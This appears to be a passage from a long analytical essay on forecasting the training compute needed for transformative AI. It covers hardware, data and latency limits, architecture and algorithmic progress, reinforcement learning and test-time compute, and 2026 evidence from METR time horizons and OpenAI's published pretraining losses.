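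The limits set by power and chips apply to a particular year, and money can raise them. Epoch AI thought developers could add large amounts of gas or solar power within three to five years of deciding to. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* (2026) suggests that supply has grown quickly, but a little more slowly than the earlier trend. Since August 2024, the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months, or grown 3.3-fold a year. The 2024 projection assumed that training runs would grow fourfold a year, so developers would have to make up the difference by training for longer, using chips more efficiently or spreading runs across several sites. The total capacity of AI chips sold each quarter has grown more slowly still, by about 2.5-fold a year. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, which leaves some room for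 their share to grow.

Data is a harder limit. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, forecast that if trends continued, developers would be training on roughly the whole stock of public human text between 2026 and 2032. Under the published Chinchilla constants, a model trained with 10^35 FLOP would need 4.4 × 10^18 tokens, which is 220 times the top of Epoch AI's range, even though that range includes images, audio and video. With the corrected constants, a model reaches the same reducible loss with about 2 × 10^16 tokens, which is at the top of the range. So whether enough data could exist also depends on which curve is right. Villalobos and colleagues suggest that developers could generate text with models, transfer what models learn from subjects with plenty of data, or find ways to learn more from each token. Any of these could change the curve as well as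 extend it.

Latency sets a limit that buying more chips doesn't remove. A training program has to pass each batch of text through the network's layers in order, then work backwards through them before it can adjust the parameters and start on the next batch. Each pass takes some minimum time. Developers can put more text into each batch, but beyond a certain size the extra text helps less and less. Larger models also need more of these steps, so eventually a run of several months is too short to complete them. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (2024) models the problem using a simplified network and the H100 chip. It finds that moving data between chips starts to waste computing capacity above 10^28 FLOP, and that runs above 10^31 FLOP are infeasible with the technology of the time. Better networks or new ways of dividing the work could raise both figures.

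These limits don't rule out meeting a requirement of 10^35 FLOP, because that figure assumes the algorithms of 2022. If algorithmic progress cut the requirement threefold a year, it would be about 1.5 × 10^31 FLOP by 2030, which is still above every power and chip estimate in the table. A tenfold yearly cut would bring it down to 10^27 FLOP by then, and none of the constraints would matter. Physical limits may still prevent researchers from ever checking the far end of the curve. On present designs, nobody could run the Chinchilla recipe much beyond 10^32 FLOP, so a bend between there and 10^35 would go undetected.

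### Which uncertainties experiments could reduce

The biological anchors and the fitted curve both give very uncertain estimates. The medians of Cotra's anchors are 13 orders of magnitude apart, and her combined distribution spans about 22. The middle 80% of Barnett and Besiroglu's distribution spans about 18, before allowing for errors in the curve. Plausible changes to the curve's slope and irreducible loss change the compute requirement by about five orders of magnitude, but most of the spread comes from their two guesses about the threshold. Going from the 15th to the 85th percentile of the guess about human judges' slowdown changes the requirement by more than nine orders of magnitude, and doing the same for the required length changes it by almost eleven.

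Better scaling experiments could considerably shrink the errors in the slope and the irreducible loss. For a straight line fitted on a logarithmic scale, doubling the range of compute on that scale reduces the error in the slope about as much as quadrupling the number of runs, so one large run can help as much as a great many small ones. At 10^26 FLOP, the published Chinchilla formula predicts a loss of 1.80 nats and the corrected one predicts 1.88, a gap that would be easy to measure by training a model with the original recipe and data. Changing the corrected estimate of irreducible loss by one standard error changes the prediction by about 0.02 nats, which should also be measurable.

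Researchers can also extend the range of the data by training smaller models, which takes much less compute. *Small-Scale Experiments* finds a usable scaling law in models of 4 million to 34 million parameters, the smallest of which train in under an hour on one chip. But small models are very sensitive to settings such as the learning rate. When the researchers tried only four combinations of settings at each size, they saw no scaling law at all. With 64 combinations the law was clear but imprecise, and they needed 256 to make it accurate. Careful tuning would remove some of the noise in published fits, but it wouldn't help if the trend bends at larger scales, and the researchers warn that extrapolating the loss compounds small errors.

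The experiment with human judges that Barnett and Besiroglu proposed would probably improve the forecast more than any of these, since it could replace the guess about the slowdown with a measurement. The required length is harder to determine, because it depends on which tasks a model must do to be transformative.

For the neural-network anchors, the horizon length alone spans nine orders of magnitude. Researchers could narrow that range by training models on tasks that give feedback after a minute, an hour or a day and comparing how many examples the models need. Neuroscientists might narrow the four-order-of-magnitude range for the brain's speed, which widens to 7.2 orders of magnitude in total training compute. Neither kind of research would show whether a lifetime, a genome or the whole of evolution is the right comparison for a training run.

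## Whether the trends survive a change of architecture or training method

The Chinchilla formula describes transformers, the kind of neural network behind most large language models. Developers have kept modifying this design since Hoffmann's team ran its experiments, and they have added training stages that the formula doesn't cover. If anyone ever trains a model with 10^35 FLOP, it will probably differ a good deal from Chinchilla.

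### What the extrapolation assumes about transformers

The curve is much easier to defend as an upper bound on the compute required than as a prediction. A prediction assumes that the curve's exponent will hold for whatever design developers use later, while an upper bound assumes only that they won't switch to a worse one. If a new design disappoints, developers can keep training transformers. If it is better, they can reach the same target with less compute than estimated.

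The bound still depends on transformers reaching the target at some finite amount of compute. If they never would, their curve gives no evidence of how much compute another method needs.

How far the requirement falls below the bound depends on what the new design changes. Some improvements change only the constant in a scaling law, so they reduce compute by the same factor at every size. A design that is twice as efficient at every size lowers a requirement of 10^35 FLOP to 5 × 10^34, which hardly matters. Other improvements change the exponent, so the factor grows with the size of the run.

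### From LSTMs to transformers

Before transformers, the leading language models were mostly LSTMs, which read text one token at a time and carry forward a memory of fixed size. Kaplan and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers on the same data. The LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a passage as well as the transformers but did worse on later tokens, where a model has more preceding text to use.

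In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured how the gap between LSTMs and transformers changes with compute. They trained LSTMs, modern transformers and transformers with several features reverted to their 2017 form, all with fewer than 30 million parameters. As compute increased, reducible loss fell with an exponent of 0.067 for the LSTMs, 0.089 for the 2017-style transformers and 0.093 for the modern ones. LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute as modern transformers to reach a reducible loss of 3.4 nats, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5.

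With those exponents, an LSTM needs about 24 times as much compute to match each tenfold increase in a transformer's compute. A forecaster who had extrapolated from LSTMs in 2016 would have overestimated the compute needed to reach each later level of loss, with larger errors for more distant targets. The estimate would still have been a valid upper bound.

If a successor improved on the transformer as much as the transformer improved on the LSTM, its exponent would be about 1.39 times the transformer's. If the two designs were equally good at 10^24 FLOP, the successor would need 7.9 more orders of magnitude of compute instead of 11, and the requirement would fall from 10^35 to about 8 × 10^31 FLOP. The 10^24 crossing point is arbitrary, but the example gives some idea of how much another such change could matter.

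The two transformers' exponents are close enough that Gundlach's team treats the changes since 2017 as affecting only the constant. If the small difference is real, though, it would grow into a nearly threefold saving over ten orders of magnitude.

### Newer designs

A new design can look better than it is if researchers test it at only one size. In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (2022), Tay, Dehghani and colleagues trained more than 100 models of ten designs, with 15 million to 40 billion parameters. The ordinary transformer improved fastest with compute, although it wasn't always the best at a given size. The Evolved Transformer, which came from an automated search, had a slightly lower loss than the ordinary transformer at the smallest size (2.45 against 2.47) but a higher loss at the largest (1.55 against 1.49).

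Performer, a design that reduces the compute needed to process long texts, did worse, with a slope of 0.25 compared with 0.54 for the transformer. These slopes aren't comparable with the exponents above, because the team trained every model for the same number of steps instead of finding the best balance of size and data for each amount of compute.

Lower loss didn't always make a model more useful, either. As the team enlarged MLP-Mixer, which replaces part of the transformer's attention mechanism, its loss fell from 2.15 to 1.61, but its score on GLUE, a set of language tests, fell from 65.4 to 57.3. A forecaster who sets a threshold in loss therefore can't assume that it works for every design.

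Some recent designs combine attention with recurrence. In *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), Merrill, Li and colleagues replaced three-quarters of a transformer's attention layers with modern recurrent layers, which are broadly related to state-space models such as Mamba. Like an LSTM, these layers carry forward a fixed-size memory, but they are much faster to train. The team compared the hybrid with a transformer and a purely recurrent model, training all three on the same data at seven sizes up to about a billion parameters.

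The exponents of the three designs were statistically indistinguishable. When the team gave them all the same exponents, the constant in the data term of the loss formula was 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the transformer. Because loss falls so slowly with data, that gap means the hybrid would need about 44% fewer tokens to make the data term equally small. A full-sized test roughly agreed, with a seven-billion-parameter hybrid needing 35% fewer tokens than a similar transformer to reach the same loss on web text.

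*How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026), by Chen, Vegesna and colleagues, provides better evidence of a changed exponent. They started training with a shallow network and added layers partway through, on the theory that networks learn simple patterns first and benefit from depth later. A standard transformer needed 1.55 times as much compute to match this method at 10^20 FLOP, and 1.8 times as much at 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP. The larger run used eight times the compute of the largest run used to fit the scaling curve, and its loss matched the curve's prediction.

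Chen's team projects a 2.7-fold advantage at 10^25 FLOP. If that advantage kept growing at the same rate, it would reach only about eightfold at 10^35 FLOP, less than one order of magnitude, so a better exponent does not necessarily bring a dramatic improvement.

The evidence is mixed on mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Gundlach's team assumes, based on earlier studies, that these models are about twice as efficient as ordinary transformers at every size. Chen's team cites scaling laws in which the models' advantage grows with compute. Tay's team found a slope of only 0.23 for one such design, the Switch Transformer, but warned that the team had scaled up its largest version badly. Without that version, the Switch Transformer improved at least as fast as the ordinary transformer.

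| Change | Main effect | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer (Gundlach and colleagues) | Exponent | 7.9-fold to 29-fold in compute, over the losses measured |
| 2017-style to modern transformer (Gundlach and colleagues) | Constant | Less than tenfold in compute |
| Transformer to recurrent hybrid (Merrill and colleagues) | Constant | 35% fewer tokens at seven billion parameters |
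| Adding layers during training (Chen and colleagues) | Exponent | 1.55-fold at 10^20 FLOP, 1.8-fold at 1.2 × 10^21 |
| Ordinary transformer to mixture of experts | Unclear | About twofold, or growing with compute |

### Gains that depend on the size of the run

Gundlach's team began looking for scale-dependent algorithms, which are improvements whose benefit grows with the size of the training run, because the known improvements didn't account for the estimated gain in efficiency. An earlier study had estimated that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. But when the team removed improvements from a small transformer one at a time, they found that most had improved efficiency less than twofold. Multiplying the separate gains, including the change from LSTMs, gave 21.7-fold, while the combined gain was only 7.9-fold.

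Scale could explain much of the difference. The team extended their curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, and estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold over LSTMs. The move to transformers accounted for a factor of 352, and the Chinchilla advice on balancing model size and data for another factor of 3.7. Together they make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. At 10^16 FLOP, the total might be only 20-fold.

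The 3,360-fold figure is uncertain because it comes from extending curves for very small models across about five orders of magnitude. Changing the difference between the LSTM and transformer exponents by 25% can lower the figure to 485-fold or raise it to 35,860-fold. LSTMs have also had much less tuning at large sizes than transformers. But the gap between the two architectures did grow within the measured range, so the basic finding doesn't depend on the extrapolation alone.

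Measuring algorithmic progress with a single annual rate is a problem because the rate can depend on which architecture is used as the baseline. Gundlach's team considers a series of mixture-of-experts models trained with more compute each year. The models seem to become about 63% more efficient annually when compared with LSTMs, but they are always twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, so measured against that baseline there is no annual progress.

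Forecasts usually treat growth in compute and algorithmic progress as separate factors to multiply. But if algorithmic gains depend on scale, slower growth in compute would also slow algorithmic progress. A gain measured at 10^22 FLOP could also be much too small to apply to a requirement of 10^35 FLOP. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* calls this weak evidence that past progress is a poor guide to future progress. The evidence does seem weak, because developers may keep finding scale-dependent algorithms and doing larger training runs that benefit from them.

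How much this biases an efficiency estimate depends on how often companies measure. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, asks whether AI systems could rapidly improve AI software without more hardware. If past gains came partly from larger training runs, estimates based on those gains would overstate what software alone could do.

In a hypothetical example from Davidson, a company trains one model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. Matching the second model with the 2025 algorithms would have taken 10^26 FLOP, so the 2026 algorithms appear to be about 3.3 times as efficient. To remove the effect of scale, the company should test the 2026 algorithms with only 10^25 FLOP. If the 2025 algorithms would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that result, the real gain at fixed compute is 2.5-fold.

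Davidson concludes that the bias is probably small, because companies are likely to compare new algorithms with recent ones every few months, and compute doesn't grow much in that time. This is reasonable for a short forecast, but a small bias compounds. Applied over ten years, his invented figures would overstate the gain at fixed compute about 18-fold. He asks companies to publish the comparison, which would support a much better estimate than guessing how they measure.

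### Reinforcement learning and test-time compute

The biggest change of method since 2020 was the use of reinforcement learning after pretraining. The model attempts a task, a program or a judge grades the attempt, and training makes successful kinds of attempt more likely. Models can learn this way to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Developers can then get better answers from the same model by letting it write more, which uses more test-time compute.

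These methods have different scaling curves from pretraining. Researchers usually plot test scores instead of loss, and a score can't go above 100%. When OpenAI introduced o1, its first reasoning model, in 2024, it published graphs on which accuracy in a mathematics competition rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. This was true both for compute spent on reinforcement learning and for compute spent answering. A straight line can describe only the middle of such a curve, which eventually has to flatten. One formula with the right shape is

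score = start + (ceiling − start) / (1 + (m/C)^s)

Here C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, m is the amount that gives half the possible improvement, and s sets how steep the curve is. A better method can raise the ceiling or reach the same ceiling with less compute. Forecasters can't tell which from runs that stop well below m, because a high ceiling with a large m gives almost the same early scores as a low ceiling with a small one. They have the same difficulty with the irreducible loss, and it is just as bad for a long extrapolation here.

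Repeated attempts show how scores can rise gradually with test-time compute. If a model solves a problem on 1% of independent attempts, it has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts and a 99% chance in 500. On a test where some problems take ten attempts and others take 100,000, each tenfold increase in compute lets the model solve a few more. But extra attempts help only if something, such as a proof-checking program, can recognise the right answer. Long reasoning wastes less compute than starting over, since the model can build on and correct earlier steps, but it can also go wrong early and never recover.

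Because of these methods, a model's pretraining FLOP no longer describes what it costs to develop and use. A rough total is

total FLOP = 6 × N × D + 8 × N × R + 2 × N × A

N is the number of parameters the model uses per token, D is the number of pretraining tokens, R is the number of tokens the model generates during reinforcement learning, and A is the number it generates for users. Generating a token takes about two FLOP per parameter, and training on it takes another six.

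Meta's largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters and took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to pretrain. If a model of that size reasoned for 50,000 tokens before answering, each answer would take about 4 × 10^16 FLOP, and a billion answers would take slightly more compute than pretraining did. For a model that has to do much of the world's work, the compute needed to run it could matter more than the compute needed to train it.

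Reinforcement learning on a trillion tokens would take about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a tenth of the pretraining compute. But if each attempt was 50,000 tokens long and got one grade at the end, the model would receive only 20 million grades, compared with feedback on about 16 trillion tokens during pretraining. If a task is so hard that the model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, the average grade also carries only about a hundredth of a bit of information, because nearly every grade is a failure. Reinforcement learning therefore works best on tasks that the pretrained model can already do occasionally.

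These long attempts resemble the kind of training example that worried Cotra when she considered horizon length. At her rate of three tokens a second, 50,000 tokens last about four and a half hours, which falls within her medium horizon. Her formula required hundreds of trillions of medium-horizon examples for a brain-sized model. If a model learns most of what it needs in pretraining, far fewer long examples may be enough, and her medium-horizon estimate would be much too high. Neither method's original calculation covers training that combines short examples, which take little compute each, with long ones that take much more.

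### A new paradigm or a continuation?

People who call reasoning models a new paradigm can point out that the old pretraining curve doesn't predict these models' gains, because pretraining loss doesn't reflect later training or longer answers. Reasoning models also require different resources, since developers need tasks that can be graded reliably and users have to pay for long answers.

Reasoning models can be seen as continuing the earlier trends because they are still usually transformers, are still trained by gradient descent, and still need extensive pretraining. Their gain can also be expressed in terms of pretraining compute. Gundlach's team cites an estimate that the shift to reasoning models was worth about as much as a tenfold increase, though with much higher running costs. A tenfold gain is small compared with the range of estimates for transformative AI, which spans many orders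 of magnitude.

A comment on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* supports describing the gain from later training stages as a multiple of compute, because a small model with those stages can match a larger one without them. But the same comment credits reinforcement learning with advanced mathematics and programming abilities far beyond those of GPT-3 and the original GPT-4. That gain is equivalent to a multiple of compute only if a larger pretrained model would eventually have reached the same level rather than levelling off below it, and nobody has trained a model large enough to find out.

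The continuation reading seems better so far for estimating how much compute is required. Reinforcement learning gives developers another way to reach a target, and they can still use pretraining alone if that turns out to be cheaper. The Direct Approach therefore keeps whatever value it had as an upper bound on training compute. It is a worse central estimate, however, because the best combination of pretraining, reinforcement learning and test-time compute may need far less pretraining than its curve implies. A complete estimate would also include running costs, because a model that needed so much reasoning that its work cost more than a person's wouldn't meet Cotra's description of a cheap virtual worker.

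### Byrnes's case for a brain-like method

Steven Byrnes, who earlier argued for a low lifetime anchor, expects a much larger break. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he predicts that language models will never be able to do things like found and run a large company without human help, even with reinforcement learning. He expects researchers to discover a different kind of learning algorithm, closer to the brain's, that could do such things after training with about a thousandth of the compute used for language models in 2022. That would be about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, if GPT-4's 2 × 10^25 is the comparison.

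Byrnes thinks one gaming graphics card might be enough both to train such a system and to run it at human speed. *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI* gives the speed of such a card as 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP per second, so 2 × 10^22 FLOP would take about seven and a half years. Training in months would therefore need several cards or even less total compute. In practice, Byrnes expects researchers to use something like ten much faster data-centre chips, which would still be cheap.

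Byrnes's main evidence is the human cortex. He describes it as a nearly uniform learning algorithm that starts out random, with the same basic circuit repeated about 100 million times. The design has to fit in a fairly small genome, and it changed little after our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. Yet people with this one design invented farming, science and spacecraft, none of which evolution had prepared them for. He concludes that there is a fairly simple learning method that researchers haven't found.

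He also cites Kaplan's comparison of LSTMs and transformers as evidence that different algorithms have different scaling curves. He argues that a larger change would make the present curves irrelevant. The comparison shows that curves can change, but not by as much as his estimate requires. In the earlier example, another improvement as large as the one from LSTMs to transformers lowered the requirement from 10^35 to about 8 × 10^31 FLOP, which is still four billion times his figure. His estimate depends almost entirely on his view of what the brain computes, and he calls it a guess that he won't defend in this essay.

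One commenter on *Foom and Doom 1* objects that quite different designs, including Mamba and a modern version of the LSTM, have matched transformers without clearly beating them, and takes this as a sign that they share a bottleneck and that most gains come from scale. Another replies that the bottleneck could come from the whole approach, as Byrnes believes. Merrill's results fit the first commenter's view a little better, but comparing variations on deep learning can't show how well something outside it would work.

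Another objection is that if such a profitable method existed, someone would already have found it. Byrnes answers that simple ideas sometimes take a long time to discover, and that a large reward doesn't guarantee a quick solution. His example is the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem that was still unsolved when he wrote, despite a $1 million prize. He also doubts that language models will find the new method themselves, though he thinks they will probably be useful tools in the search.

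Cheaper compute may also help researchers discover new algorithms. One commenter estimates that 3 × 10^23 FLOP, perhaps as much as a human brain uses in a lifetime, cost about $200,000 in 2025 and would cost around $30,000 five years later. Many more researchers could then afford to test unfamiliar algorithms at that scale. This makes a discovery more likely if the right algorithm exists and needs no more compute than a brain uses, but it is not evidence that either is true.

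If Byrnes is right, the algorithms of 2025 might not produce transformative AI with any amount of compute. Forecasters can give his view some probability, but they can't work out how much by extrapolating the transformer's curve.

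## What frontier models since 2020 show

Nobody has announced a brain-like algorithm of the kind Byrnes expects. Since Bio Anchors came out, developers have kept training transformers with more compute and better methods. Those models are the only direct evidence of what a given amount of compute can do.

### How far training runs have grown

GPT-4 (2023) used nearly 70 times as much training compute as GPT-3 (2020). Since then, Meta has published a compute figure for Llama 3, but most leading developers keep theirs secret for competitive reasons, as IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) notes.

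Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish partly broke this silence on 4 December 2026, when he said that most of the Claude models the company had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP each. He clarified that this includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). Outside estimates had assumed far more, according to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), an article for the news site Paktechstan.

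The word "most" allows for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, points out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have taken more than 10^26 FLOP. He provisionally puts Fable 5 at 3 × 10^26 and guesses about 1.5 × 10^27 for the next, larger model. Anthropic has postponed that model's pretraining to January 2027.

| FLOP | Training run or biological anchor |
|---|---|
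| 3 × 10^23 | GPT-3 (2020) |
| 10^24 | A human brain over 32 years, at Carlsmith's central speed |
| 2.5 × 10^24 | PaLM (2022) |
| 2 × 10^25 | GPT-4 (2023) |
| 3.8 × 10^25 | Largest Llama 3 model (2024) |
| Less than 10^26 | Most Claude models released in 2026 |
| 10^26 | A human brain over 32 years, at the top of Carlsmith's range |
| 3 × 10^26 | Fable 5 (2026), Nesov's working figure |
| 1.5 × 10^27 | Anthropic's next model (2027), Nesov's guess |
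| 10^28 | Cotra's median for the lifetime anchor |

In physical FLOP, developers have passed the unadjusted lifetime figure but none of Cotra's six medians. Her medians assume 2020 algorithms, so the comparison must also count six years of algorithmic progress. The next table starts from 10^26 FLOP and applies Epoch AI's best guess for that progress of tenfold a year, the ends of its 80% interval, and the older threefold estimate.

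| Yearly algorithmic gain | Effective compute in 2020 terms | Medians passed |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 6 × 10^27 | None |
| Threefold | 7 × 10^28 | Lifetime |
| Tenfold | 10^32 | Lifetime, short horizon |
| Fiftyfold | 1.6 × 10^36 | Lifetime, short horizon, genome, medium horizon |

The answer depends almost entirely on a poorly known number. The rows span more than eight orders of magnitude, and tripling the physical compute would add only half an order of magnitude to each. The conversion also ignores gains that depend on scale.

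One careful measurement came out below even the twofold row. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) measures how much of the gain came from better data and how much from better models. Patel and Han took a public training recipe and a public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on different combinations, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 FLOP, six years of better data gave a 12-fold saving in compute, and six years of better recipes gave a 3.7-fold saving. Together they gave about a 44-fold saving, or a little under twofold a year.

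This probably understates progress at the frontier. Patel and Han think the main value of the newer recipes was to keep very large runs from breaking down, which a test at 10^19 FLOP can't detect. They also suspect that careful filtering of data helps small models more than large ones, which would make the test overstate frontier progress. They could test only what companies had made public.

### What the models can do

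GPT-3 could write a passable essay, and GPT-4 could write many short Python functions. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses a measure that covers more of the record, called the time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time.

According to the newsletter Understanding AI, the time horizon on programming tasks was about two seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, and about three hours for GPT-5. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 4 hours 50 minutes by the end of 2025. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) explains this result. One of METR's longer tasks, speeding up a trading program by writing special code for graphics chips, takes human programmers about eight hours.

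METR originally estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, puts the doubling time for models since 2024 closer to three and a half months, or about tenfold growth a year. At either pace, time horizons would grow from Opus 4.5's level to an eight-hour working day in the first half of 2026, and the strongest models of late 2026 do often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. By November, METR was finding these capabilities harder to measure, a difficulty noted in the full title of its update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

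Models have also moved from competition problems to research mathematics. In December 2026, Paktechstan reported OpenAI's announcement that its AI had disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which says that any four-dimensional space that can be stretched into a sphere can be stretched into one smoothly.

Benchmark tasks are tidier than the real work that matters for transformative AI, though. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the two using data that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. At 80% success instead of 50%, the time horizon implied by benchmark scores is 33 times what OpenAI found internally and 41 times what Google found. If real work simply lagged behind benchmarks, a 33-fold gap would mean a lag of about three years at the old pace or a year and a half at the new one. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's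 internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted, so the lag may be getting longer.

Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI derives from many benchmarks, also began rising faster. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to the ECI, time horizons, an index of mathematics tests and an index built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. For the first three, the best fit was one straight line for non-reasoning models and a separate line for reasoning models, which started higher and rose two to three times as fast. WeirdML showed no such break. It gives a model only five attempts and no tools, and developers haven't concentrated on that kind of problem. Epoch AI warns that other abilities may not have accelerated as much as programming and mathematics, which are easy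 to grade automatically and so well suited to reinforcement learning.

The speed-up makes it harder to infer a compute requirement from these trends. *METR Time Horizons* cites an estimate that training compute historically grew three- to fourfold a year, about as fast as time horizons did, so ten times the compute came with very roughly ten times the horizon. After 2024, horizons grew tenfold a year with no matching increase in the growth of compute. A forecast based on the earlier relation would therefore have overestimated the compute needed for an eight-hour task.

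Part of the speed-up might be temporary. A commenter on the post looked at the tasks models complete 80% of the time and saw little progress after GPT-4, then a rapid rise as developers scaled up reinforcement learning, then a return to roughly the old slope after o3. Other commenters suspected that the most recent 50% figures were noisy, and said some METR staff did too.

### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

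Benchmarks become less informative as models approach full marks, and their scores combine the effects of pretraining with those of everything done afterward. Loss has neither problem, but until November 2026 no leading company had published its own loss over several generations of models. Pachocki then released the losses of 13 OpenAI base models on company code that was not in their training data. He wanted developers to agree on common limits based partly on loss, and to hold back at each limit until they could monitor their models better.

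GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and GPT-4o, from 2024, 0.904. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 0.761 and an unreleased model 0.732. These later figures come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of charts from OpenAI and Anthropic. If the losses are in nats, the geometric average of the probability given to the correct next token was about 40% for GPT-4o and 47% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

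Most of that improvement came very late. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. The steady fall began with GPT-5.3.

METR fitted two straight lines to the losses of the released models, with a break in February 2026. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, worked on the analysis, and she and Denain left out the unreleased model. Loss fell by 0.022 a year before the break and by 0.156 a year after it, about seven times as fast. The ratio is uncertain because there are so few points after the break, and 机器之心 gives METR's range as four to ten.

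### Why a scaling law alone would predict slowing

If compute grows by the same factor every year, loss on a scaling curve falls by less each year. With the published Chinchilla exponent and compute growing fourfold a year, the reducible loss shrinks by 19% a year. Starting from 0.22 nats, it falls by 0.042 in the first year, 0.034 in the second and 0.028 in the third.

OpenAI's models did the opposite, so something besides steady growth along one curve must have happened. How unusual the change was depends on how much of the loss is irreducible. The unreleased model reached a loss of 0.732, so at least 0.17 of GPT-4o's 0.904 was reducible, and possibly much more. The table below estimates how much more effective compute a model would need to go from GPT-4o's loss to GPT-6.2 Astra's. It uses the Chinchilla exponent, which comes from ordinary text and may not suit code. The last column assumes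 that effective compute normally grows 12-fold a year, fourfold from hardware and threefold from algorithms.

| Reducible part of GPT-4o's loss | Growth in effective compute needed | Years of normal growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3,500-fold | 3.3 |
| 0.3 | 67-fold | 1.7 |
| 0.5 | 9-fold | 0.9 |

About two and a half years separate the two models. In the lower two rows, normal growth would produce the whole improvement in less time than that, so it is unclear why so little of it appeared before 2026. In the top row, normal growth would take longer, so OpenAI must have found something unusually good. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) reports that Pachocki himself raises the unknown floor as one of the difficulties.

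### A late scale-up, better methods, or an artefact

The flat stretch in OpenAI's loss before 2026 looks like a choice. OpenAI trained one base model with a clearly lower loss, GPT-4.5, at 0.876, but its reasoning models o1 and o3 stayed close to GPT-4o's level. Reinforcement learning was giving large gains, so there was less reason to pay for a better base. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, argues in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) that pretraining never stopped improving and was just less exciting than reasoning. If OpenAI returned to pretraining in 2026 after several years of building bigger data centres and developing better methods, the loss would drop quickly, then more slowly once those accumulated improvements had been used. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, the loss fell by an average of roughly 0.06 a year, well above METR's early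 slope and well below its late one.

McCandlish, of Anthropic, says that much of the recent gain in capability came from algorithms and not just from more compute. Kaplan, also of Anthropic, thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP in one training run, though he still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for the experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning around that run. Nesov guesses that new pretraining methods in 2026 gave about a threefold gain in effective compute. That is only a small part of a 67-fold increase, so if his estimate is right, OpenAI would also have needed much larger runs or a backlog of earlier improvements.

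AI systems may have sped up the improvements by helping to find them. The timing fits, since the break in the loss curve came soon after models began to handle tasks lasting several hours. But *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training methods, with AI contributing to them, could come as early as 2027. His forecast suggests he doesn't think the burst has already happened.

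The blogger nostalgebraist doubts that help from AI explains a related acceleration at Anthropic. In a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger points out that the slope of each company's ECI trend roughly doubled just once, OpenAI's in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration, because agents weren't good enough then. The simplest explanation is that both companies got the same boost from large-scale reinforcement learning, Anthropic later than OpenAI. This is a good argument about the ECI, but it doesn't apply to pretraining loss, which developers measure before that kind of training starts.

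The curve may also have bent because of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries about this. Mowshowitz doubts it but agrees that it could be true, and notes that OpenAI admits the sample of code is small. The small sample matters less because OpenAI tested every model on the same code. An unusually easy file would lower all 13 losses together and leave the bend roughly where it was.

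Changes of tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, are a more serious problem. OpenAI switched tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and may not have corrected for it. Suppose a model's total loss on a file is 225 nats. The loss per token is 0.90 if the file is cut into 250 tokens and 0.94 if it is cut into 240 longer ones, though the model predicts the file equally well. That difference is more than a year and a half of change on METR's early trend, so the slow slope before 2026 could be quite wrong. But for a tokenizer change alone to lower the loss from 0.904 to 0.761, the new tokenizer would have to produce 19% more tokens from the same code. Newer tokenizers have mostly had larger vocabularies, which means fewer tokens.

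The sample contains only code, which might matter more. Raschka mentions the share of code in the training data as one of the unglamorous things developers adjust. A company that wanted better programming agents would probably train on more code, and its models would then improve more at predicting code than at predicting a history book.

A late scale-up combined with several years of better methods seems the most likely explanation, mainly because it relies only on things we know happened. But the published data can't rule out the other explanations.

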